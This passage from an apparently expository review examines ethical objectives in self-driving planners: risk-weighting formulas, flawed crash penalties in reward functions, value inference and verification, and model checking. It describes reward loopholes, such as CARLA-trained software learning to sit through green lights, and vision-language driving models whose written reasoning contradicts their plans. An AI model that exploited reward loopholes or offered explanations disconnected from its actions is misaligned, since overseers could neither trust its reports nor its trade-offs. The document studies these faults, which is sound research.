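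The problem doesn't depend on these particular figures. With n road users, adding one unit to the lowest risk raises the total-risk term by 1/n and lowers the equality term by 2/n. The planner avoids levelling down only if the weight on equality is less than half the weight on total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations.

The total-risk term also divides by the number of road users, so the planner allows more added risk for the same time saving when more road users are present. Suppose a faster path lowers the time cost by 0.001 and the weight on total risk is 1. Considering only these two costs, the planner takes the faster path if it adds less than 0.002 to the summed risk of two road users. With twenty road users, the limit is 0.02, ten times as high.

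The extra people need not be in danger. Eighteen pedestrians on the far pavement would reduce the weight the planner gives to the risk facing the one cyclist the car is about to pass.

Geisslinger and colleagues averaged the risks so that the balance between the principles would not shift with the number of people present. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't require the balance between risk and time to shift instead. The maximum acceptable risk limits how dangerous the faster path can be. In an emergency with no valid paths, the calculation excludes time, and dividing every path's total by the same number doesn't change which total is lowest. The distortion therefore mainly affects ordinary driving.

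More seriously, the total-risk and responsibility terms, taken on their own, would sometimes reward the planner for putting a person in more danger. In the preprint, the planner divides the total-risk term by the number of road users, n, but doesn't divide the responsibility term. With five road users, each person's risk has a coefficient of 1/5, or 0.2, in the total-risk term. If one of them has a responsibility, r, of 0.3, the planner subtracts 0.3, which leaves −0.1, so increasing that person's risk lowers the sum of the two terms. This happens whenever r is greater than 1/n. With twenty road users, a responsibility of 0.06 would be enough, and a heavy vehicle might get that much for its mass alone.

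The researchers clearly didn't intend this. According to the text of the preprint, a responsibility of 1 would only cancel a person's contribution to the total-risk term, and the planner never tries to endanger responsible people without benefit. Both statements would be true if the responsibility term were also an average. The coefficient in the example would then be 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14.

One copy of the preprint also misprints J_R as J_B at the end of the risk formula, which would cancel the total-risk term. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has the correct symbol. The missing division could be a similar error, although both versions omit it. The code determines what the car does, so the printed formula is a reason to inspect the code but doesn't prove that the planner is faulty.

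### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing planners. Some reproduce recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. They cover towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. In each scenario the researchers ran the ethical planner, a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users could not interact with the car.

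Most of the estimated risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Accounting for risk lowered these values for every group. The ethical planner exposed the car's occupants to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision would injure them more severely.

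The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents, but still concluded that the accidents essentially confirmed the risk results.

That conclusion seems too generous. The ethical objective is meant to protect other people, but the accidents showed little sign that it did so better than a selfish objective. They don't show that it failed, either. The harm to each group totalled no more than about 30 across all 2,000 scenarios, on a scale where 1 is the greatest harm one collision can cause, so a few crashes could have changed the ranking. None of the three planners minimised only total risk, so the test also can't show whether the equality and worst-off terms lower total harm or raise it.

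### Counting risk from both sides

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that risk differs according to whose perspective the planner takes. For example, when an automated car overtakes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and then cuts in front, the manoeuvre may be safe by the car's calculations, but the other driver doesn't know it's coming. They criticise the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring differences in both uncertainty and severity. They are right about uncertainty, but the planner's harm model does give higher harm values to lighter and unprotected road users.

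Their own planner repeatedly computes a short sequence of movements, carries out the first one and starts again. It balances risk against keeping to a planned route and speed. The researchers gave it three objectives. The egoistic objective uses the risk from the car's perspective, and the altruistic one uses the car's estimate of the risk from other road users' perspective. The collective objective averages the two.

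Models of how well other people can predict an automated car are still at an early stage, so the researchers set the uncertainty in those predictions by hand at low, moderate and high levels. They used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 involving merging traffic and 65 recorded on a US motorway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic objective and three times with each of the other two.

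Compared with the egoistic objective, the collective one raised the car's own estimated risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the estimated risk for each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Tolksdorf and colleagues also reported the combined risk, which was as low or lower under the collective objective at every level of uncertainty. The percentages alone can't show this, because they start from different amounts.

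This result is close to what one would expect, because the researchers scored each planner on the average of the two risks, and only the collective planner was designed to minimise that average. The size of the trade-off is more informative, because it suggests that a car can, by its own estimates, make other people safer with only a modest increase in risk to its occupants.

More surprisingly, the altruistic planner had the worst total, below even the egoistic planner's. Tolksdorf and colleagues explain that it put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. At the T-junctions, its average distance from the nearest vehicle was 3.6 to 4.0 metres between centres, compared with 4.1 metres for the egoistic planner.

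The way the researchers calculated risk suggests that the altruistic planner did badly partly because it ignored information that would have helped it protect other people. When the planner estimates the risk as another driver sees it, it assumes that this driver will move exactly as predicted, and considers only the driver's uncertainty about the car. The possibility that the driver will do something unexpected counts only towards the car's own risk, which the altruistic planner ignores. It will therefore pass close to a driver who can supposedly predict the car well, even if the car can't predict the driver. That endangers both of them, because either one can cause a collision by doing something unexpected.

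The collective planner has a related weakness because it relies on knowing how attentive other drivers are. When they had low uncertainty about the car, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and waited for a larger gap. This is sensible if the car has that knowledge, but in these tests the researchers supplied it. If a real car wrongly assumed that a driver had seen it, it would merge aggressively in front of someone who was not prepared for it.

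The results may not hold for other kinds of traffic because T-junctions make up 80 per cent of the scenarios. The printed formula for the overall average would give T-junctions even more weight, because it multiplies each scenario's risk cost by the size of its group. Tolksdorf and colleagues also reported only the risk costs that the planner calculates, not the number of crashes or injuries.

### Choosing the lowest of many estimates

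A planner that compares many paths and chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk tends to choose a path whose risk it has underestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten paths all have a true risk of 0.010, but the planner's estimates range from 0.006 to 0.014. It chooses the path with an estimate of 0.006 and appears to have cut the risk by 40 per cent, although all ten paths are equally dangerous.

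The curse may help explain the mismatch in the 2,000 scenarios. The ethical planner chose paths with low estimated risk to other people, so it would tend to pick those where the estimate was too low. The selfish planner didn't use those estimates, so its choices would not be skewed in this way. Some of the gap between the two planners in estimated risk could therefore come from errors in the estimates, and the gap in accident harm would be smaller, as the researchers found. The small number of accidents could also account for the mismatch, and the published results can't separate the two explanations.

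Tolksdorf and colleagues found independent evidence that the estimates were poor. They used the same prediction network, Wale-Net, which often gave physically impossible predictions that were also overconfident, especially for the first moments ahead. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one from a simple model that assumes constant speed and turn rate.

Overconfidence matters because collision probabilities usually come from the thin tails of the predicted distribution. Suppose the network predicts a cyclist's sideways position with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the car would hit her if she moved two metres towards it. Under a bell curve, the chance of that is about 3 in 100,000. If one cyclist in a thousand swerves that far, perhaps to avoid a pothole, the planner underestimates the risk by a factor of about thirty. With a standard deviation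 of 0.7 metres, the planner's estimate would be roughly 2 in 1,000, so a fairly small change in the predicted spread can turn a large underestimate into an overestimate.

Detection errors also distort the risk estimates, and they may affect some groups more than others. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, that training data may under-represent some groups, and that current systems can't always tell how many people are present. A planner that uses a fair formula could therefore still expose children to more risk than adults.

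### Conflicting principles and the case for braking

Better estimates would not settle how to combine the ethical principles. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that they can directly conflict.

The worst-off term plausibly takes a principle out of context. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to John Rawls, who argued that a just society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Rawls meant this rule for the basic institutions that shape people's whole lives, not for small-scale decisions. The planner's version also ignores probability. At a given speed, it treats a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian the same as a one-in-ten chance. Slowing down reduces the term, but keeping further away from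 her doesn't, unless it removes all chance of a collision.

The power γ is meant to compensate for this. If the largest harm value is 0.6 and γ is 1, the term equals 0.6, far larger than typical risks of a few thousandths. If γ is 10, the term shrinks to about 0.006. But a harm value of 0.3 then shrinks to about 0.000006, so the planner would largely ignore the worst-off person whenever the worst possible injury was only moderately likely to be serious. The preprint requires only that γ be at least 1, so even with "equal weights", the worst-off term's influence depends heavily on the γ chosen.

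Medical ethics has a similar dispute. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress based their approach on a few broad principles, and Bernard Gert and his co-authors replied that such principles give no guidance when they conflict. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both books.

Geisslinger and colleagues, who designed the planner, seem not to have published a separate reply, but their preprint contains part of an answer. They argue that no single principle is enough and that society should agree on the weights. On this view, the weights exist to settle conflicts between the principles, so such conflicts aren't a defect. That is a fair response to the objection that the principles conflict, but it means the planner has no complete ethical objective until somebody chooses the weights. It also doesn't answer the objection that a principle designed for one purpose may make little sense for another.

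Paulo and Kirchmair later wrote a book on regulating moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and Hölzer reviews it in the article mentioned above. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. Like Roff, he objects to basing practical recommendations on cases whose outcomes are known for certain. Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when defending the use of trolley cases but then tell regulators that probabilities matter.

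Hölzer also disputes the book's evidence that the public wants cars to save the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent of participants in one survey preferred to save more lives even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. According to Hölzer, the supplementary data appear to show that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and 17.9 per cent chose to save more lives. If he is right, the survey is evidence against public support for minimising total harm in a dilemma.

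He proposes that a car facing a crash should brake by default rather than swerve. Swerving is justified only if the software can reliably estimate the extra danger, which is difficult when other road users may react unpredictably or be out of view. Leaving the road adds hazards such as loose surfaces, obstacles and rolling over.

Hölzer cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that allows evasive manoeuvres under three conditions. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

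If its estimates are accurate, a planner that minimises risk should do at least as well as one that always brakes, because braking is one of its options. The case for braking by default therefore depends on the estimates being unreliable. The optimiser's curse strengthens that case, because a planner might compare one braking manoeuvre with hundreds of swerves, and the swerve with the lowest estimated risk is likely to look safer than it is.

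A car that always brakes will sometimes hit a pedestrian it could have avoided by moving into an empty lane. A compromise would be to swerve only if the estimated risk of swerving is lower than that of braking by a clear margin. Engineers could base the margin on the size of past errors in the estimates.

### Traffic that does not react

In both sets of simulations, the other road users made the same movements whatever the automated car did. This makes it easier to compare planners fairly, since each one faces the same traffic. But it can produce crashes that would not happen on a real road and hide others that would.

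If the automated car merges into a tight gap, a real driver behind would probably brake, but the simulated one continues at the same speed and may hit the car. The simulation then exaggerates the danger of assertive driving. It can also exaggerate the danger of cautious driving. If the automated car brakes early for a cyclist, a simulated vehicle behind may drive into it, although an attentive driver would have slowed down.

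The simulations also leave out harm that the car causes without touching anyone. If the car swerves to protect a cyclist and two drivers collide while trying to avoid it, the car's risk cost doesn't include their injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues explicitly assume that the car's movements don't affect the risk between other vehicles. Geisslinger acknowledges that treating risks from different road users as independent ignores how those road users interact. A planner scored this way could appear to reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto people whose injuries aren't counted.

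Non-reactive traffic is especially unsuitable for testing the responsibility term. Part of the argument for that term is that people will behave more carefully if they know the car gives less weight to those who cause danger. Simulated pedestrians who never change their behaviour can't show whether they will. They also can't exploit a car that yields by repeatedly stepping in front of it, so an objective that protects others may look better in simulation than it would after people got used to it.

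Engineers could replace the fixed traffic with simulated drivers who respond to the car. That would remove the crashes with vehicles that fail to brake, but the results would then depend on the model of human behaviour. If the planner used the same model for its predictions, the car would face only behaviour that the planner predicted, and the test would miss the unpredicted behaviour that causes many collisions.

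## Finding out what a driving system values

Because the ethical planner's formulas are public, a reader can work out by hand that they sometimes reward levelling down. This kind of check is harder when a formula adds up many terms over thousands of time steps, and many driving systems have no formula to read. In both cases, it helps to look at which whole outcomes the system chooses over others. For example, if it chooses a crash over a late arrival, something is wrong with its trade-offs.

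### Sanity checks for a written reward

In reinforcement learning, software learns to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A reward function gives it points at every time step, and training adjusts its policy to raise the return, which is the total for a whole drive.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. The checks also work on cost functions, and an analyst can apply most of them without a car or any trained software. Four identify definite faults: the function rewards driving habits instead of results, scores a clearly worse drive above a better one, sets too high a tolerance for risk, or contains a loophole that the software can learn to exploit. The other four identify warning signs: an important outcome may be missing, two terms may count the same outcome, the engineers may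 have tuned the function until the trained software behaved well, or the published description may be incomplete.

Rewarding a car's driving habits is called reward shaping. Engineers do it because a learner that earns points only on arrival gets almost no feedback at first, whereas a penalty for straying from the middle of the lane soon teaches it to steer. But the penalty remains after the car has learned to steer, so the car still loses points when it moves over to give a cyclist room. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues recommend using those methods and keeping the shaping rewards separate from the true reward.

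Loopholes can be harder to foresee, and engineers may find them only by watching what trained software does. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) describe one in the reward for Roach, an earlier planner that they trained in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The reward gives the car points for matching an ideal speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car standing at a red light gets full points. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. The software sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red.

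### The price of a crash

The checks that matter most for harm compare whole drives. Knox and colleagues compared three, in which a car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or stays parked. Almost everyone would rank reaching the destination first and crashing last. A reward function that scores the crash above staying parked fails the check for preference ordering, even if each of its terms looks sensible on its own.

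A function that fails won't necessarily produce software that crashes on purpose, since a successful trip scores even higher. The ranking matters when a successful trip is doubtful, for example in a snowstorm or with a faulty sensor, and the right decision may be not to drive.

A function that ranks the three drives correctly can still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, the researchers calculated an indifference point, the probability of success at which driving and staying parked score the same on average:

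G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the return for each drive, and p is the indifference point. If the car's real chance of success is higher than p, the function favours driving.

If a 10 km trip scores 100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash halfway, the equation becomes 0 = 100p − 900(1 − p). The probability of success, p, is then 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. Those nine trips cover 90 km and the failed one covers 5 km. The function therefore gives driving a higher average score than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 95 km.

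Suppose the engineers want one crash per 500,000 km instead. Each crash then has to cancel out about 50,000 successful trips worth 100 points each, so it must score about −5 million. A penalty of nine times the reward for a trip is too small by a factor of more than 5,000, even though it looks severe.

The score for staying parked also matters. If the engineers deduct 50 points whenever the car runs out of time, p falls to 0.85 and the function allows one crash per 62 km. This lowers the safety standard by a third, even though the crash penalty hasn't changed.

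Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the weights aren't arbitrary. If the 100 points in the example stand for a trip worth $10, the 5 million points stand for a crash costing $500,000. That is far more than the cost of a dented door and far less than the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. One penalty can't be right for both a dented door and a death, so a reward meant to minimise harm also has to depend on how severe the crash is.

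### What the checks found

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. In 13 of them, the reward function clearly gave credit for habits such as overtaking, staying in the same lane or steering straight. The researchers examined ten papers in detail and could score all three drives using the reward functions from nine. Seven of those nine functions gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

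The table shows four of the nine rewards: the original one for CARLA (2017), one for a roundabout (2019), one for turning at an intersection (2018), and one for LeTS-Drive (2019), which drives among crowds of pedestrians.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Successful trip | Accepted crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | No limit |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 | No limit |
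| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | One per 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | One per 1.02 km |

The CARLA reward gave the car 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. A crash also ended the drive, so the car lost the points it could still have earned, but a car that crashed halfway kept the roughly 500 points it already had.

The roundabout reward deducted one point for every second and 10 points for a collision. If something blocked the road, a car that waited more than 10 seconds would lose more points than one that drove into it.

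The LeTS-Drive crash score of −2,342 comes from that system's published formula. The appendix by Knox and colleagues gives −516, which looks like a mistake, because only −2,342 leads to their final answer of 1.02 km.

All nine functions would score driving above parking even for a car that crashed as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The researchers roughly estimated that rate by multiplying the crash rate for drivers of that age by 37. The strictest function, the one for LeTS-Drive, would still score driving above parking if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

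These figures depend on assumptions about speed and trip length. LeTS-Drive's trips were only about 40 metres long, which makes its distance per crash look especially bad. With the same scores and 10 km trips, the function would accept one crash per 256 km, and the drunk teenager would still drive about eight times as far between crashes. One of the seven functions that preferred the crash came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. All nine functions belonged to research projects, so the results show how researchers wrote rewards at the time but are weak evidence about cars in commercial service.

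The way researchers wrote the reward functions probably explains the results. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed theirs, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. A team working this way sees only the behaviour that comes up in training, so it has no particular reason to check how the function would score a car that never sets off.

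Harm to people hardly features in these functions either. LeTS-Drive assigns the same penalty to hitting a pedestrian as to hitting a static obstacle at the same speed. Raising the penalty would make the car avoid both more carefully, but would not lead it to hit the obstacle rather than the pedestrian.

### Why penalties stay small

In practice, crash penalties in the millions can prevent software from learning to drive. If a crash scores −5 million, driving scores better than staying parked only when the software crashes on fewer than about one trip in 50,000. Software that has just started training crashes on most trips, so it will soon learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs to improve.

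Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer two ways round it. Engineers can start with software that already drives fairly well, or they can begin with a small crash penalty and increase it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward matches the standard people want. The researchers argue that the true reward is part of the definition of the task, so it shouldn't be lenient just because the current learner drives badly.

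This seems right in principle, but they left it to later work to show that it succeeds in practice. Crashes may also be too rare during training for it to work. Jaeger and colleagues trained their planner on 300 million samples, 30 times more than earlier work in CARLA. At ten samples a second, the usual rate in that simulator, and the trained planner's average speed of 16.4 km/h, that is about 140,000 km. Software that crashed once per 500,000 km would probably get through all of that training without a crash. It can't learn from a penalty that never applies, so engineers also need to score the dangerous situations that come before crashes.

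### Rewards since 2025

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) built a reward that does this. They surround each vehicle and obstacle with a "risk field", a penalty that is highest at the minimum clearance and fades almost to zero beyond a desired distance. One version uses fixed distances, and another accounts for the speeds and accelerations of both the car and the other object. They also removed the penalty for running out of time, so that a car could wait at a blocked road or a busy intersection without losing points. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, their reward led to 21 per cent fewer collisions on average than the rewards they compared it with.

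Knox and colleagues counted a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping, and by that standard the risk field is a hint about how to drive. It is a better hint than most, because closeness at speed does make injury more likely. But the car could still reduce its penalties by keeping its distance in situations where nobody was in danger.

The same checks can be applied to the scores for the end of a drive. Before weighting, success adds up to 1 point and a collision subtracts between 0.5 and 1, depending on the car's speed. With staying parked at 0, the three drives rank in the right order. But one successful trip can cancel out a crash at top speed, so these scores alone set a very low standard. How the full function trades crashes against successful trips also depends on the points for progress along the way and on a weight that Abouelazm and colleagues tuned by experiment. Making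 the penalty depend on speed is an improvement, but the penalty for a collision at walking pace is still more than half the penalty at top speed, while a pedestrian's risk of injury rises much more steeply with speed.

Jaeger and colleagues instead made the reward simpler. Their planner, CaRL, earns points only for completing its route, up to a total of 100. Minor faults such as speeding reduce the points earned at that moment. A collision ends the drive and deducts 1 further point.

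A crash halfway therefore scores 49, staying parked scores 0 and success scores 100, so the function fails the check for preference ordering. Suppose a CaRL car is halfway along its route and can either stay put for good or try to squeeze past an obstruction. Completing the route would earn it 50 more points, while a crash would lose it 1. Squeezing past has the higher expected score unless the chance of a crash exceeds 98 per cent.

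The researchers kept the penalty small so that, early in training, the software would not lose points by starting to drive. They also designed the reward to match the benchmark's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. A parked car completes none of the route and scores 0, the lowest possible score, so a crash can never score worse than staying parked. Anyone who optimises for this benchmark adopts this ranking of outcomes. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, a collision reduces the score to 0, so a crash at least cannot score higher than a parked car.

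Yet CaRL drove far more safely than Roach on the same routes, with 85 per cent fewer vehicle collisions and almost no pedestrian collisions. The benchmark always gave it a route to complete, and completing the route without a crash earned the most points. Software that fails the check can therefore still drive well on average, but the failure is a reason to doubt how it will behave when the safest thing to do is give up on the route.

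CaRL's reward is also odd for anyone interested in harm because the final penalty for running a red light, whether or not the car hits anyone, is 1 point, the same as for a collision.

Some of the newest designs score a crash lower than standing still. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds. Any collision in a chunk scores −5, while a stationary car makes no progress and scores roughly zero. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still adds points for speed and deducts them for leaving the centre of the lane. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the terms in use, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car could accumulate indefinitely. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous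 Driving* (2025), most rewards are still weighted sums, and too many terms can obscure the main objective.

A few teams now have language models design the reward. In a sample from *LearningFlow* (2025), the model recommends a collision penalty "substantial enough to discourage risky maneuvers" from the start of training. In one from *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), the model treats collisions as a minimal concern at first, because the practice road is nearly empty, and emphasises smoothness and efficiency. Starting with a small penalty fits the advice of Knox and colleagues, provided somebody justifies its final value. Calculating an indifference point would replace the word "substantial" with a crash rate that other people could accept or reject.

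### Inferring values from behaviour

These checks all need a function to score the drives. A system that learned to drive by imitating people may not have one, and a company that has one may keep it secret. In either case, an analyst can try inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the system's behaviour. Engineers also use this method on recordings of human drivers to get a reward function without writing one.

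The method assumes that the driver chose the best available option by the driver's own standards. Each choice then says something about the weights behind it. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, with these invented figures:

| Way of passing | Risk to the cyclist (thousandths) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 | 6 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Close | 9 | 1 |

Suppose also that the car minimises w × risk + delay, where w is the number of seconds of delay it will accept to avoid one thousandth of risk. If it always chooses the medium pass, 4w + 3 must be less than the wide pass's total of 2w + 6, so w is below 1.5. It must also be less than the close pass's total of 9w + 1, so w is above 0.4. The observations fit every value between 0.4 and 1.5, so one car could give the cyclist's safety more than three times as much weight as another and still pass her in exactly the same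 way.

The difference might show up on another road. Suppose the car must choose between a pass with a risk of 6 and no delay, and one with a risk of 3 and a three-second delay. If w is 0.5, the weighted totals are 3 and 4.5, and the car picks the lower total, which is the riskier pass. If w is 1.4, the totals are 8.4 and 7.2, so it picks the safer one.

More observations narrow the range of possible rewards, but never to just one. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves behaviour unchanged. As Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any driver.

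Mistakes also make a car's values hard to infer from its driving. A car that passes close to a cyclist because its cameras missed her follows the same path as a car that detected her but gave her little weight. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer the same low weight for both, although the first car needs better perception and the second needs a different objective. Serious conflicts between people's safety are also rare in ordinary driving, so recordings contain little information about the choices that matter most to an ethical objective.

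Abouelazm and colleagues add that the method needs a lot of good data, generalises poorly and produces rewards that are hard to explain. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the correct one, but they think their sanity checks could catch some errors. An analyst could use the learned reward to score a crash, a parked car and a successful trip, as with a written reward.

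### A driving test for values

A tester may not need to know the exact weights. Someone who approves of the medium pass only has to know that w lies between 0.4 and 1.5, and can find that out by asking whether the system ranks medium above wide and whether it ranks medium above close. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into a kind of "driver's test". They looked for the shortest set of questions that would separate systems whose values match the tester's from those whose values don't.

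They define a match by results. Let R be the tester's reward function, V* the best return that any policy can achieve from a situation s, and V^π the return that the robot's policy achieves, both measured by R. The robot is aligned to within ε if, for every situation s:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

If ε is zero, the robot always does as well as possible by the tester's standards. Its reward function may differ from the tester's, as long as every policy that is best under its own function is also best under the tester's.

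The test is built from the same inequalities as the cyclist example. Each comparison between a good action and a worse one rules out some combinations of weights. Many comparisons rule out only combinations that others already exclude, so the tester can drop them. For a small grid world in which a robot had to reach a goal without entering water, two questions were enough.

Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulation, where each question required choosing the better of two paths near another car. They first took the preferences from a simulated human with a known reward function. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original hundred questions. In a pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72 per cent. A licensing authority could hardly use a test that is wrong more than a quarter of the time,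 but the pilot suggests that real preferences contain enough information to justify developing the method further.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions, including that the robot is rational, meaning it always picks the best action under its own reward function. As Roff pointed out, real planners only approximate this, so a car might rank two paths correctly when presented with both and still fail to find the better one in traffic.

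The tester and the robot must also describe the world with the same features, and their rewards must be weighted sums of those features. Suppose a car has learned to keep further away from expensive vehicles. If the tester's features don't include a vehicle's price, the test may contain no question that reveals this. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption, but say that features can be as complex as necessary and that robots can learn to notice when a person's answers depend on a feature the robots lack.

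The tester also needs access to more than the robot's actions. The exact test works if the tester can see the robot's weights, its rewards, its estimates of future reward or its preferences between paths. Exact verification is impossible from actions alone, because a good action today doesn't prove that the robot would act the same way in the same situation tomorrow. A regulator who watches a car on the road, or puts it through manoeuvres on a test track, sees only its actions. Formal proof doesn't rely on sampling behaviour, but it needs a written rule to prove.

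### Do stated reasons control the driving?

Some recent driving systems appear to make their values easier to examine, because they write out their reasoning about the scene before producing a path. They use vision-language models, which are language models that also take in images. If the path really depends on the written reasoning, an investigator could read there how the system weighed a cyclist's safety against a delay.

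Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested which parts of its training material a driving model's planning depends on. They took about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recordings of human driving and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to write an explanation for each driver's path. They then trained several models on this material. The inputs were camera images and a text giving the car's current motion, recent movements and navigation goal. The researchers left some of these parts out of some versions to see how the planning changed.

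The scores below are out of 100 and come from three-second drives in simulated traffic that did not react to the car.

| What the model used | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and written reasoning | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and text, no reasoning | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Text only | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images and reasoning, no text | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Leaving out either the reasoning or the cameras made almost no difference. The model with reasoning had slightly fewer collisions, but the gap was about eleven cases in 2,800 test scenarios, which could easily be chance.

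Song and colleagues also interfered with a trained model as it ran. When they replaced the driving decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene, the score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. In another test, they left the images alone but mirrored the car's recorded sideways movements, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned manoeuvre switched sides. They inspected the outputs by hand and found that the reasoning contradicted the plan in every sample they tested, for example by correctly supporting a left turn when the model planned a right turn.

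The researchers conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. The evidence is strong for these models because the researchers changed the reasoning directly and the plan stayed much the same. The results held for two open models and for a third system whose designers had tried to make it depend less on the car's recorded motion. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model without special driving training, also followed a false motion reading while describing the scene correctly.

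The benchmark may be partly responsible. Most cars keep moving much as they were over three seconds, so a model can score well by extending its recent path. A model with no view of the road can score 92.5, so the benchmark does little to reward using visual information or reasoning about it. The score also hides a great deal of harm, since a car that collided once in every 40 drives of three seconds each would be lethal on a real street.

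Further training with rewards did not restore the link, possibly because the researchers rewarded the model for accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct output format. None of these depends on whether the plan follows from the reasons. Rewarding agreement between the plan and the reasons might work better, though a model could also earn that reward by choosing a path first and then writing a justification to fit it.

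An investigator shouldn't treat a car's explanation as evidence of its values without testing whether the explanation is connected to how the car drives. An explanation that the car moved over to protect a cyclist may describe the scene accurately but have had no influence on the steering.

The same kind of intervention could help measure the values themselves. A tester with access to the software could simulate one overtaking scene many times, changing only how much a wider gap delays the car, and record the delay at which the car stops giving the cyclist more room. Repeating the test with a traffic cone in place of the cyclist would show how much of the extra room was for the cyclist's sake.

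## Proving that software follows an ethical rule

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that software meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Simulating an overtaking scene many times, by contrast, shows only how a car behaves in the versions the tester ran. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, formal verification can't discover a learned system's values, but it can show whether software follows an ethical rule that someone has written down.

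### Checking every state

Model checking is one of the main methods. An analyst describes the software as a set of states, which are snapshots of everything it keeps track of, and the transitions between them. The analyst writes the requirement in a formal logic, and a program called a model checker examines every state the software can reach. If the software can break the requirement, the checker reports the steps that lead to the violation.

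*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) describes a robot with two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow a path if there is one. The obstacle and the path can each be present or absent, so there are four possible inputs. Suppose the robot must always try to stop when it detects an obstacle. If the program runs the path rule first, the robot will break this requirement when both are present. A tester who tried only the other three inputs would miss the fault, but a model checker tries all four.

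Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a billion states, and positions and speeds on a real road can take infinitely many values. Analysts therefore simplify, often by checking only the part of the software that makes high-level decisions.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking on an ethical rule for an uncrewed aircraft. A software agent makes the aircraft's decisions using "beliefs", which are stored statements such as "the brakes have failed". The agent normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If no such plan applies, or the current one isn't working, it requests alternatives from a separate planner. The planner labels each alternative with the ethical principles it might violate, and the agent picks the least unethical.

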